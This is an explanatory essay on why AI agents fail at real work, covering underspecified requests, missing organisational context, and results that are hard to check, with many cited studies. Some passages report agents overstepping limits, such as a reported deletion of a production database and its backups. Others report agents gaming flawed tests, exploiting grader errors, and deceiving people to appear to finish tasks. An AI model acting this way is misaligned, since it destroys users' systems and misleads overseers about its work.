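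Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar readiness to act on 69 tasks involved in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They changed only the wording of each request and kept the environment fixed. Among runs in which an agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% when the request named its target exactly, but in 8.6% when the request used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would have hit a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). The models were small or have since been overtaken (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4), and they ran without a person confirming each command, so the rates may not hold for the best current agents. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2026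 incident outside their experiment, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS.

### How much questions recover

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI studied what happens when somebody does answer. They started with well-specified tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. A language model split each set of instructions into pieces of information. It rated each piece by how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, then removed one or two. In a payroll task, for example, it removed the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings but kept the names of the files and columns.

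Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each altered task several times, because it is hard to judge whether a gap matters just by reading the task. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the attempts ended differently, and benign if every attempt reached the right result. They discarded tasks that the deletion had turned into different but valid ones. For instance, "Find all users" is a complete request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. The final collection of 285 tasks contains 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign gaps.

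They then let agents question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions. On MCP-Atlas, the five models they tested solved an average of 96% of the original tasks in at least one of three tries. That average fell to 44% when information was missing and rose to 73% when agents could ask questions, recovering a little over half of the loss. The same three figures were 66%, 30% and 37% on TheAgentCompany, and 91%, 73% and 79% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the benefit came on tasks with outcome-critical gaps. On those tasks in MCP-Atlas, asking questions raised the share Claude Opus 4.5 solved from 14% to 70%. It already solved 90% of the tasks with benign gaps without asking.

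The two studies disagree about whether vague information is worse than missing information. Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, however, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" produced more outcome-critical gaps than deleting it. The amount of information removed may explain the difference. Removing a whole goal leaves an agent little to work with, whereas replacing one detail with a vague phrase can keep the agent from noticing that there is a choice to make.

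### When a question is worth its cost

A question costs a person's time and a wrong guess costs rework. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, $R$ the cost of discovering and repairing the mistake, and $c$ the cost of the question. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$p\,R > c$$

Suppose an agent preparing a quarterly report doesn't know whether "quarter" means the calendar quarter or the company's financial one. Its guess has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and asking takes five minutes of a manager's time, including the interruption. Suppose also that dealing with a wrong guess takes people a tenth of the time the task would take a skilled person, because they have to read the result, find the fault and explain it. On a one-hour task, a mistake takes six minutes to deal with, so guessing takes a minute and a half of people's time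 on average, and the agent should guess. On a 40-hour task, a mistake takes four hours to deal with, so guessing takes an hour on average, and the agent should ask. With these numbers, asking saves time on tasks longer than 3 hours 20 minutes.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general form of this rule. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want and calculates the expected value of acting now. For each possible question, it estimates how much the answer would improve its choice, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the largest net gain, and acts once no question has a positive one. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

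Asking is also more useful on long tasks because they tend to contain more gaps. If a task has five independent gaps and an agent has an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. Asking about one gap raises that to 41%. If the agent has already settled the other four, asking about the last one raises the chance from 80% to 100%. A question is therefore worth more when the agent also resolves the remaining gaps, and an agent that asks about only some of them may gain little.

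*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps that an agent had to resolve to pass. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and solved 39% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, compared with 91% when it had all the information. On programming tasks, it asked about 35% of the gaps and solved 9% of the tasks, compared with 69% when it had all the information.

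An answer also becomes less useful as the agent does more work based on an assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the tasks made by Pu and colleagues and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the run. On MCP-Atlas, agents with a missing goal solved 40% of tasks if they never received it, 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Missing inputs lost their value more slowly. These results come from only 18 model–task pairs for goals and 28 for inputs, and the pattern varied between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, even a goal supplied nine tenths of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%. Wasted work, however, grew with delay on all three benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from less than one action to about ten.

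Agents therefore have good reason to ask early, but they often can't see a gap in the instructions until they have started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written request, without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible agent would explore briefly first, then ask before doing anything that depends on the answer. The agents Gulati and colleagues watched did not do this. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

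Agents can adjust how often they ask questions to how available the user seems. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions across 300 runs in the first case and 124 in the second. Answers raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive, so fewer than half as many questions produced about two thirds of the benefit. The rule above treats each question in isolation, so it doesn't address whether an organisation can handle all the questions its agents ask.

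### Exact instructions for the wrong thing, and wishes that form late

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a buyer who contracts for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday, at $200, doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas or to demand delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Read literally, the contract gives a definite answer in both cases, but the wrong one. The definition of "well-specified" at the start of this section concerns only whether instructions give an answer. A task can therefore be well-specified and still misspecified, if the instructions draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable where the requester would not have.

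Suppose the engineer with the billing bug receives an exact rule for splitting the fee, but the rule assumes 30-day months and the customers' contracts promise a split by calendar days. If the test invoices use the same rule, the repair will pass every test and still overcharge customers. An agent can notice some errors like this because the instructions contradict themselves. Trinh and colleagues planted gaps in instructions, and 22% of them were contradictions, including a request for statistics on northern California schools that named southern ones. If the instructions are consistent, the mistake can be found only by comparing them with something else, such as the contracts. Benchmarks with complete instructions and matching tests leave this risk out, so they overstate how often an agent's result would satisfy the person who asked for it.

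The cost rule fails in a different way when a requester doesn't yet know what they want. A manager might ask for a chart of billing complaints and realise on seeing it that she needs a list of the customers most likely to leave. Asking her at the start would not have helped, because she had no answer to give. The usual remedy is what contract theorists call planned renegotiation, in which the parties agree on a rough version and expect to revise it once they know more. An agent can do this by showing a rough draft early. Then $c$ is the time the manager spends looking at the draft, and $R$ stays small because little work depends on it yet. Because agents can produce drafts quickly, she may be able to reject three in the time it would have taken her to write a full briefing. The experiments described here don't measure this situation, because they begin with complete instructions and remove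 or obscure parts of them, so a correct answer always exists. The recovery that Pu and colleagues measured can't be assumed to carry over to requesters who don't yet know what they want.

### Can better models work out what people mean?

There is good evidence that models can fill some gaps in their instructions, and if they keep getting better at inferring intent, underspecification might soon stop mattering. Agents consistently resolved the 70 benign gaps in Pu and colleagues' collection correctly. When background was missing on MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of tasks without asking any questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the altered tasks, and being able to ask questions didn't improve its results, perhaps because the existing code supplied much of what the instructions lacked. Ji and colleagues found that agents often coped with a vaguely worded intention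 as long as the request identified its target.

But models that do better with complete instructions don't reliably do better with incomplete ones. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest when averaged over the six kinds of gap. The models Trinh and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 86% to 91% of database tasks with full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so their results show that strong models from early 2026 often failed to recognise when they had little chance of inferring what was missing. The results can't show how well models infer intent in general. None of these studies tested the models released in November 2026.

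An agent can infer only information that has left some trace. A more capable agent will find more of the answers that lie in a company's files, a profession's conventions or the requester's earlier choices. But Dong and colleagues argue that even a very capable agent cannot work out which flight to London to book if the traveller's budget and tolerance for stopovers appear nowhere. Nor can it work out a refund policy that nobody has decided on. In such cases, a better model can at most recognise the gap and ask about it.

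That skill appears to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for asking relevant questions that filled gaps in the instructions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database work and programming. Such training could replace many wrong guesses with questions, but a person would still have to answer them.

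## Knowledge that insiders have and the AI lacks

A capable agent can fail at work that an ordinary employee finds easy, because the employee knows things about the organisation that the agent doesn't. In the experiments on incomplete instructions, researchers removed information that the requester had and could have written down. People at work leave out much more than that, often without noticing. If everyone on the billing team knows that the largest customer pays under a special arrangement, nobody mentions it in the request. An agent usually starts a job without this background knowledge, and unless somebody has saved notes for it, it starts the next job without it too. Even the small gaps in context that fit into a benchmark cut the success rate of Huang and colleagues' agents from 76.5% to 19.4%.

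### Three kinds of context

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the value of context with the example of a maintainer, someone responsible for a piece of software, who is fixing a bug. The maintainer knows the code well enough to find the faulty part quickly, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. The maintainer can also guess a likely cause from past bugs in the same program. An outsider would have to acquire each of these advantages differently.

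Some context is written down but hard to find. A newcomer can read all the code, old emails and policy documents, but has difficulty searching through them and telling which of several contradictory policies is still in force.

People know other context that they have never written down. A colleague could state the organisation's priorities in a sentence, but an outsider has to know to ask. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much valuable knowledge is held this way, scattered among many people and soon out of date, so no central planner could collect it. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. A manager trying to write a complete briefing for an agent has the same problem on a smaller scale.

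People acquire the remaining context only by doing the job. A maintainer may have a strong hunch about a bug without being able to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face in a crowd, for instance, but can't say how. AI systems can still learn some tacit skills, and they recognise faces well after training on millions of examples. But a single program may have had only a few dozen serious bugs, which gives an AI system little to learn from.

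### The time horizon with an insider as the yardstick

Kwa and colleagues measured how much context helped with work on METR's own code. They took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from an internal code repository and split one in two, making six jobs. Maintainers did the work, contractors attempted four of the jobs, and agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six.

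Three of the jobs took a maintainer five minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long comes from these four jobs. Context also helped people judge the results. Maintainers reviewed a solution in 3.5 minutes on average and mostly agreed, while contractors took eight minutes and agreed much less.

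The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. The simplest job for maintainers, adding comments to ten files, took them five minutes and took a contractor an hour and a half. With a measured horizon of 39 minutes, o1 should usually succeed at a five-minute task, yet none of the three models completed this one in about 30 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did complete another five-minute job, adding a step that creates a missing folder.

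However, contractors and agents struggled for different reasons. Contractors often had to look up the tools the project used. The agents could already use these tools but seemed to have trouble with the larger body of code around the task. Their similar performance may therefore not last as models improve.

Suppose that an outsider takes $k$ times as long as an insider on every job. A task that takes an insider time $u$ then takes an outsider $ku$, and METR's success curve becomes

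$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log ku)\big) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \tfrac{h}{k} - \log u\big)\Big)$$

The horizon is $h/k$ when measured in an insider's time. But being an outsider might instead add a fixed 80 minutes or so to any job, for setting up and reading the code. This rule fits the four jobs about as well, since contractors needed 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers. The table applies both rules to the horizons of two models, assuming a 40-hour working week.

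| Headline 50% horizon | If outsiders are 5 times slower | If outsiders are 18 times slower | If outsiders need 80 more minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.4 hours | 40 minutes | 10.7 hours |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 8 hours | 2.2 hours | 38.7 hours |

Four short jobs can't show which rule holds for long ones. A job that takes an insider a week probably draws on more context than a newcomer can absorb in 80 minutes. But newcomers learn as they go, so they are unlikely to stay 18 times slower all week. A factor of five seems a reasonable guess for jobs of a few hours, which is still more than twice ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in the human times.

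A constant factor would delay automation but not prevent it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models need about eight months to make up a factor of 5 and fifteen months to make up a factor of 18. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that their forecast for a one-month horizon depended far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Halving o1's horizon delayed the forecast date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

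The delay would be longer if the gap between benchmarks and high-context work widened as models improved. This could happen because developers train models extensively on problems that a program can grade. METR acknowledges in its notes on the limits of the time horizon that it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate how well such models do in real use. The comparison covers three models, all from 2024, so it can't show whether the gap has changed since.

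### Why people still write their own emails

Most emails take much less than an hour to write. When the best models reached a one-hour horizon in 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked why people were still writing their own emails. Models could already compose a fluent reply faster than anyone can type. Its essay lists what an AI would have needed to answer emails received over the previous year. A reply about a possible job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. A follow-up to a conversation about a project depends on what people said in it. Someone who asks for advice on working in Epoch's field needs an answer from a person who knows what the work is like.

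An employee may need only two minutes to write such a reply because they already know what to say from the rest of their job, so the time taken is a poor measure of how hard the email would be for a stranger. Giving the AI access to a calendar is easy, but according to the essay, full automation might also require firms to record in-person conversations. That would raise security and privacy problems, and people would have to accept having much of their day recorded.

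Missing context is only one of the essay's explanations for slow automation, along with differences between fields and the need for reliability. The essay doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

### A project is more than its tasks

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a blog essay by a software engineer, argues that dividing a project into small tasks loses what people learn from the work, even if agents can do every task. A programmer who finishes one part of a project understands the problem a little better and may have found a handy way to test the code. Over months, these small discoveries can add up and lead to a different design. If a separate agent does each part and its memory is then discarded, none of this learning builds up.

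Three people built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, and they could easily keep the entire system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for analysing the logs of large web applications, took about 100 person-years. Its senior engineers could look through a month of faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. They developed that skill through years of work on Scalyr itself, and small projects don't require or teach it.

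On this view, an agent that can complete a one-month project may be far from ready for a ten-year one. The essay also quotes a draft forecast with the opposite view, that planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes are much the same at every scale, so an agent that can do them on a very hard task should soon manage longer ones. Kwa and colleagues make a related argument about context. After about a month, new employees are finishing settling in and starting to be useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as they do.

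That argument assumes that the agent can find the context and will remember it. METR's original tasks are self-contained, so horizons measured on them can't show whether this is true. The tasks also involve no collaboration, while METR notes that most human work lasting months does. METR also says it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of independent work or three years with a manager's usual feedback.

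How much this matters may depend on the field. One commenter on the essay, who has experience with language model research, replied that projects in that field usually last three or four months and that even the larger ones are easy to divide up. If so, agents could automate much of AI research before they can run a large, old software system.

### Does AI help people who already have the context?

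An insider who works with an AI can supply some of what it lacks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how much AI helped 16 developers on their own projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

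Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two concern context. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, and developers reported that it didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project. The other three were the size of the projects, the AI's unreliable output and the developers' excessive optimism about AI. The study was too small to test each explanation with confidence, but preliminary tests of agents working alone also suggest that context mattered. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules, all of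 which a regular contributor handles by habit.

Those results apply to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When AI was allowed, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

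METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

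The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true benefit is larger than its estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed with AI of three times their speed without it, and said the work they produced was worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff, who know how inaccurate such estimates were in the first trial, gave the lowest figures for value of any group.

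The move from a slowdown to a probable speedup doesn't show that AI now has the context it lacked. Developers may be supplying that context more efficiently, or the models may make fewer mistakes of other kinds. If missing context were the main obstacle, AI should help most on young and unfamiliar code. But in the second trial, the new developers, whose projects included smaller and less mature ones, had the smaller measured gain. This is only weak evidence that missing context isn't the main obstacle, because the confidence intervals are wide and the data leave out some tasks.

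### What the user knows about the problem

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating measured how well users understood their problem, regardless of whether they could program. An accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

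Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions of the same type, subject, estimated value and month. When sessions ran into trouble, novices also gave up more often, ending 19% of those sessions with a failure and no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

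Expert users also got more work out of each instruction. Their typical prompt led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice's. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Much of the context therefore reached Claude through the user's choice of goals and approach.

The study may overstate the effect of expertise, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It treated what users asked it to verify as one sign of expertise and passing tests as one sign of success, so a user who asked for tests was likely to score higher on both. But some of the effect is probably real. The share of sessions that at least partly succeeded, a measure that didn't require evidence like passing tests, also rose from 77% for novices to more than 90% for intermediate users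 and above.

Anthropic's scale doesn't separate knowledge of an organisation from knowledge of a field, so it can't show how much insiders contribute. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests that an agent benefits greatly from a user with a working grasp of the problem and only a little more from a leading expert.

### Search, longer prompts and memory

An organisation can put more documents in an agent's prompt or let it search for them. Both methods help only with context that is already in writing. The banking tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, measure how well these methods work. The agent serves a customer, played by another model, and must find the bank's rules in about 700 linked policy documents. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that the best published models succeed about 25% of the time when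 they search for the rules, and about 40% when the prompt already contains the documents they need.

Perfect search would therefore add only about 15 percentage points, and most attempts would still fail. On these tasks, applying the rules to a particular customer seems harder than finding them. A longer context window, which lets a model process more text at once, is unlikely to help more than perfect search would. A prompt with all 700 documents would include the right ones but also hundreds of irrelevant ones. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, a longer list of numbers in the prompt was enough to make small models less accurate.

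Tablan and colleagues then tested whether agents could learn from experience by keeping notes. After each conversation, the agent could write a short rule about what to do in a given situation, and it could search these rules later. The agents attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. For Mistral Large, an open model, notes based on success or failure raised the average success rate to 1.6 times the rate without notes, and notes based on corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only with corrections, improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

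Each model's notes also helped the other. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from reading Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet gained 7 from reading Mistral's. An organisation might therefore be able to keep some of what its agents have learned when it changes models.

This was a favourable test of memory. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, the feedback was always correct, and the same tasks came back, so a note could contain the solution to the task at hand. Even so, the gains were limited. Sonnet started at about the same level as it did without memory, so its success rate on the three later rounds must have averaged about 45%, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure.

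Notes can also mislead an agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one kind of bug can end up in the prompts for other kinds when all the rules share one store. Condensing an agent's record to save space can also lose information, and it lost 60% of the facts in a study by Zahn and Chana that Tablan and colleagues cite.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to learning on the job, because its assignments build on one another without repeating. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each. In one sequence, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the later fixes that affect the team's chips, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, and adapts the fixes to the old design. It then prepares a security review and a notice for customers. An agent must satisfy all of an assignment's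 criteria, about 27 on average, to reach the next one. The table shows results with one submission per assignment.

| Assignment | Claude Opus 5: passed, of all 120 | Claude Opus 5: passed, of those reached | GPT-5.6 Sol: passed, of all 120 | GPT-5.6 Sol: passed, of those reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 49% | 62% | 33% | 56% |
| 3 | 38% | 76% | 23% | 72% |
| 4 | 25% | 67% | 13% | 57% |
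| 5 | 20% | 80% | 12% | 88% |

Opus 5, the best of the models tested, completed only 20% of the sequences. But even an agent that had no difficulty learning from earlier assignments, and had a 79% chance of passing each of the five in a sequence, would complete only 31%. Most of the decline therefore comes from having to pass five assignments in a row. The agents' success rate doesn't fall steadily across the assignments they reached. Later assignments are harder because they have more criteria, but agents reach them only in sequences that have gone well so far, so we can't tell from these results how much the agents learned. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring how much memory contributes would require a comparison with agents that start each sequence without it.

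The scaffold, the software that manages an agent's notes among other things, made a large difference. When agents could revise a failed submission once, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in one scaffold and 17% in another. Better scaffolds could improve how agents use context without any change to the models, though these two scaffolds differ in more than how they handle memory.

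### Training on the job and recording more of it

Training a model further on an organisation's own work might capture some tacit knowledge that nobody can write down. Tablan and colleagues explain that this is often impractical because it requires costly infrastructure, can make the model lose abilities it already had, and requires new safety tests after each update. Neither their study nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested this approach, since both kept the models themselves unchanged.

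Recording more meetings and conversations would preserve priorities and agreements that people state aloud but never write down. Epoch AI argues for this without experimental evidence. The recorded context would also be hard to find. An agent might have to pick out one remark from thousands of hours of meetings, work out whether it still holds, and apply it correctly. Models often failed at that last step in the banking tasks, even when they had the right documents. People may also speak less openly if they know they are being recorded. And a recording can't supply a reason that the maintainer was never able to put into words.

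## Tasks whose results are hard to check

Even with complete instructions and every relevant document, an agent can produce work that nobody can grade quickly. If the billing team asks for a design that later engineers will find easy to maintain, years may pass before anyone knows whether it got one. Without a quick way to check the work, an agent has trouble catching its own mistakes, and developers have trouble training a better agent. Checkability may therefore affect how fast AI improves more than specification or context does.

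### A theorem, a forecast and a joke

Exercises in mathematics and programming are usually both well-specified and checkable, so the two properties are easy to confuse. A request to prove a stated theorem is well-specified because the statement and the rules of logic determine what counts as a proof. The task is also checkable if the proof is written in a formal language, because a program such as Lean can then verify every step.

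A ten-year forecast can be just as well specified, but nobody can score it for ten years. Suppose someone asks for the probability that a certain city will have more than a million residents on 1 January 2037, according to the national statistics office. If it does, a forecaster who said 60% scores better than one who said 40%, but it would take many such forecasts to show which of them is more skilled.

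The task "Write a joke for Maria's leaving party" is vague, and no list of rules would settle what counts as a good joke. But the result is quick to check, because her colleagues will laugh or not within seconds. The check does need people, and a different audience might react differently.

A quick check is useful even without further training, because an agent can keep trying until an attempt passes. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A check lets the agent find and submit the successful attempt, whereas without one it has to pick blindly and its chance stays at 30%. Real attempts are less independent, since agents fail some tasks every time, but an agent that can check its work still has a large advantage.

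### How practice against a test improves a model

Developers train models for checkable work with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For the billing bug, one round of training could go like this:

1. The model receives the faulty function and the instructions, and writes eight different repairs.
2. A test program runs each repair on the old invoices. It gives a reward of 1 if all the totals match and 0 if they don't.
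3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each repair's own reward. If two repairs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing repair gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly, which makes the choices in the passing repairs more likely and the choices in the failing ones less likely.

In a common form of the method, the adjustment to the parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

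$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_i$ is one of the $n$ attempts, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The term $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt. Nobody has to show the model a correct repair or even know one, but the model has to succeed sometimes. If all eight repairs fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing.

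Slow feedback can be a much greater obstacle to training a model than expensive feedback. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task per round, for 100 rounds. That requires 1.6 million scores. If a program takes a minute per score, the scoring uses about 27,000 hours of computer time, which the developer can spread over many machines. If an expert takes 20 minutes per score and earns $100 an hour, the scoring costs about $53 million and occupies about 270 experts for a year. A large AI company could afford that for work it cared about. But if each result takes a year to appear, 100 rounds take a century, because each round uses attempts by the model that the previous round produced.

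AI has improved fastest in areas where results are easy to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's June 2026 progress report found that, when progress was easy to verify, agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Examples include finding security flaws, making programs faster, and rebuilding an existing program without seeing its code, where the agent's version can be compared with the original at every step. Agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

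A test that is easy to run doesn't guarantee fast progress, however. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that a program can score, though it had too little data to detect a change reliably. It suggests that developers had not focused their training on the benchmark's setup, in which models work without external tools. More training on tests also brought no sudden leaps at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, even on agentic software engineering. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Horizons have grown faster since then, but the episode suggests that easily run tests allow steady improvement but do not by themselves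 produce leaps.

### Graders made of people or of other models

When no program can test a result, developers can ask people to score it, or train another model to predict the scores people would give. Both methods extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing a helpful reply. They work least well when people can't tell whether an answer is right.

People who grade a long report in a few minutes reward what looks right. They may miss an invented figure or a flaw in the reasoning, and training a model on their scores doesn't penalize the errors they miss. Giving graders more time helps, but each score then costs more. For a forecast or a research direction, even unlimited time might not be enough, because the evidence needed to judge it doesn't exist yet.

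A model can grade millions of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose a developer uses a grader to pick the best of 100 answers, and the grader's errors vary as much as the answers' true quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen answer will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for a perfect grader.

Consistent mistakes are worse. If a grader overrates long or confident answers, training will push the model towards length or confidence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model in place of human judgment, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against those graders. The scores given by the smaller graders kept rising, but the scores given by the large model rose at first and then fell,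 as the language model learned to exploit the smaller graders' errors. Making these graders larger and training them on more data postponed the fall, so a better grader allows more useful training.

Another approach is to have experts write a list of criteria for each task and have a model check the work against each one. "Does the memo mention the filing deadline?" is much easier to answer than "Is this good advice?" This makes part of a judgment task checkable, but only the part that experts can list in advance, so a memo can meet every criterion and still recommend the wrong course.

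Automatic tests have flaws too, and agents exploit them. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks from its collection and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because it had found confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on or scoring errors. The June progress report also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. With an automatic test, though, a person who notices a flaw can often repair it, which makes every later score more accurate.

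### How messy METR's tasks were

Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how such difficulties affect agents by rating tasks for messiness. They listed 16 factors and gave each task one point for every factor it had, leaving out the single-step tasks that take seconds. The table groups the factors by topic.

| What the factors concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Checking the work | No means of checking comes with the task; scoring isn't fully automatic; it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise |
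| Instructions | The scoring criteria aren't explicit; the solution must also handle cases that the instructions don't mention |
| Information | The agent must seek information out; the situation is novel; the task comes from real life |
| Surroundings | Conditions change during the work; resources are limited; starting again is difficult; some mistakes are irreversible; the work needs real-time coordination; something exploits poor choices |
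| The agent itself | It must modify itself; it must improve itself |

Kwa and colleagues then compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from its length. Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about eight percentage points. They also split the tasks into a less messy and a messier half and tracked both across successive models. Success improved at a similar rate on both halves, and they saw no sign of a plateau or of much slower progress on the messier half.

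This is some of the best evidence that messiness delays automation without stopping it, but even the messier tasks in the study were not very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If success rates kept falling by eight percentage points per messiness factor, success on a research paper would be 47 to 96 points lower than on an average METR task of the same length. The trend can't stay linear over that range, because success rates can't fall below zero. The result therefore gives little guidance about work as messy as research. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify its use as a bellwether of AI progress.

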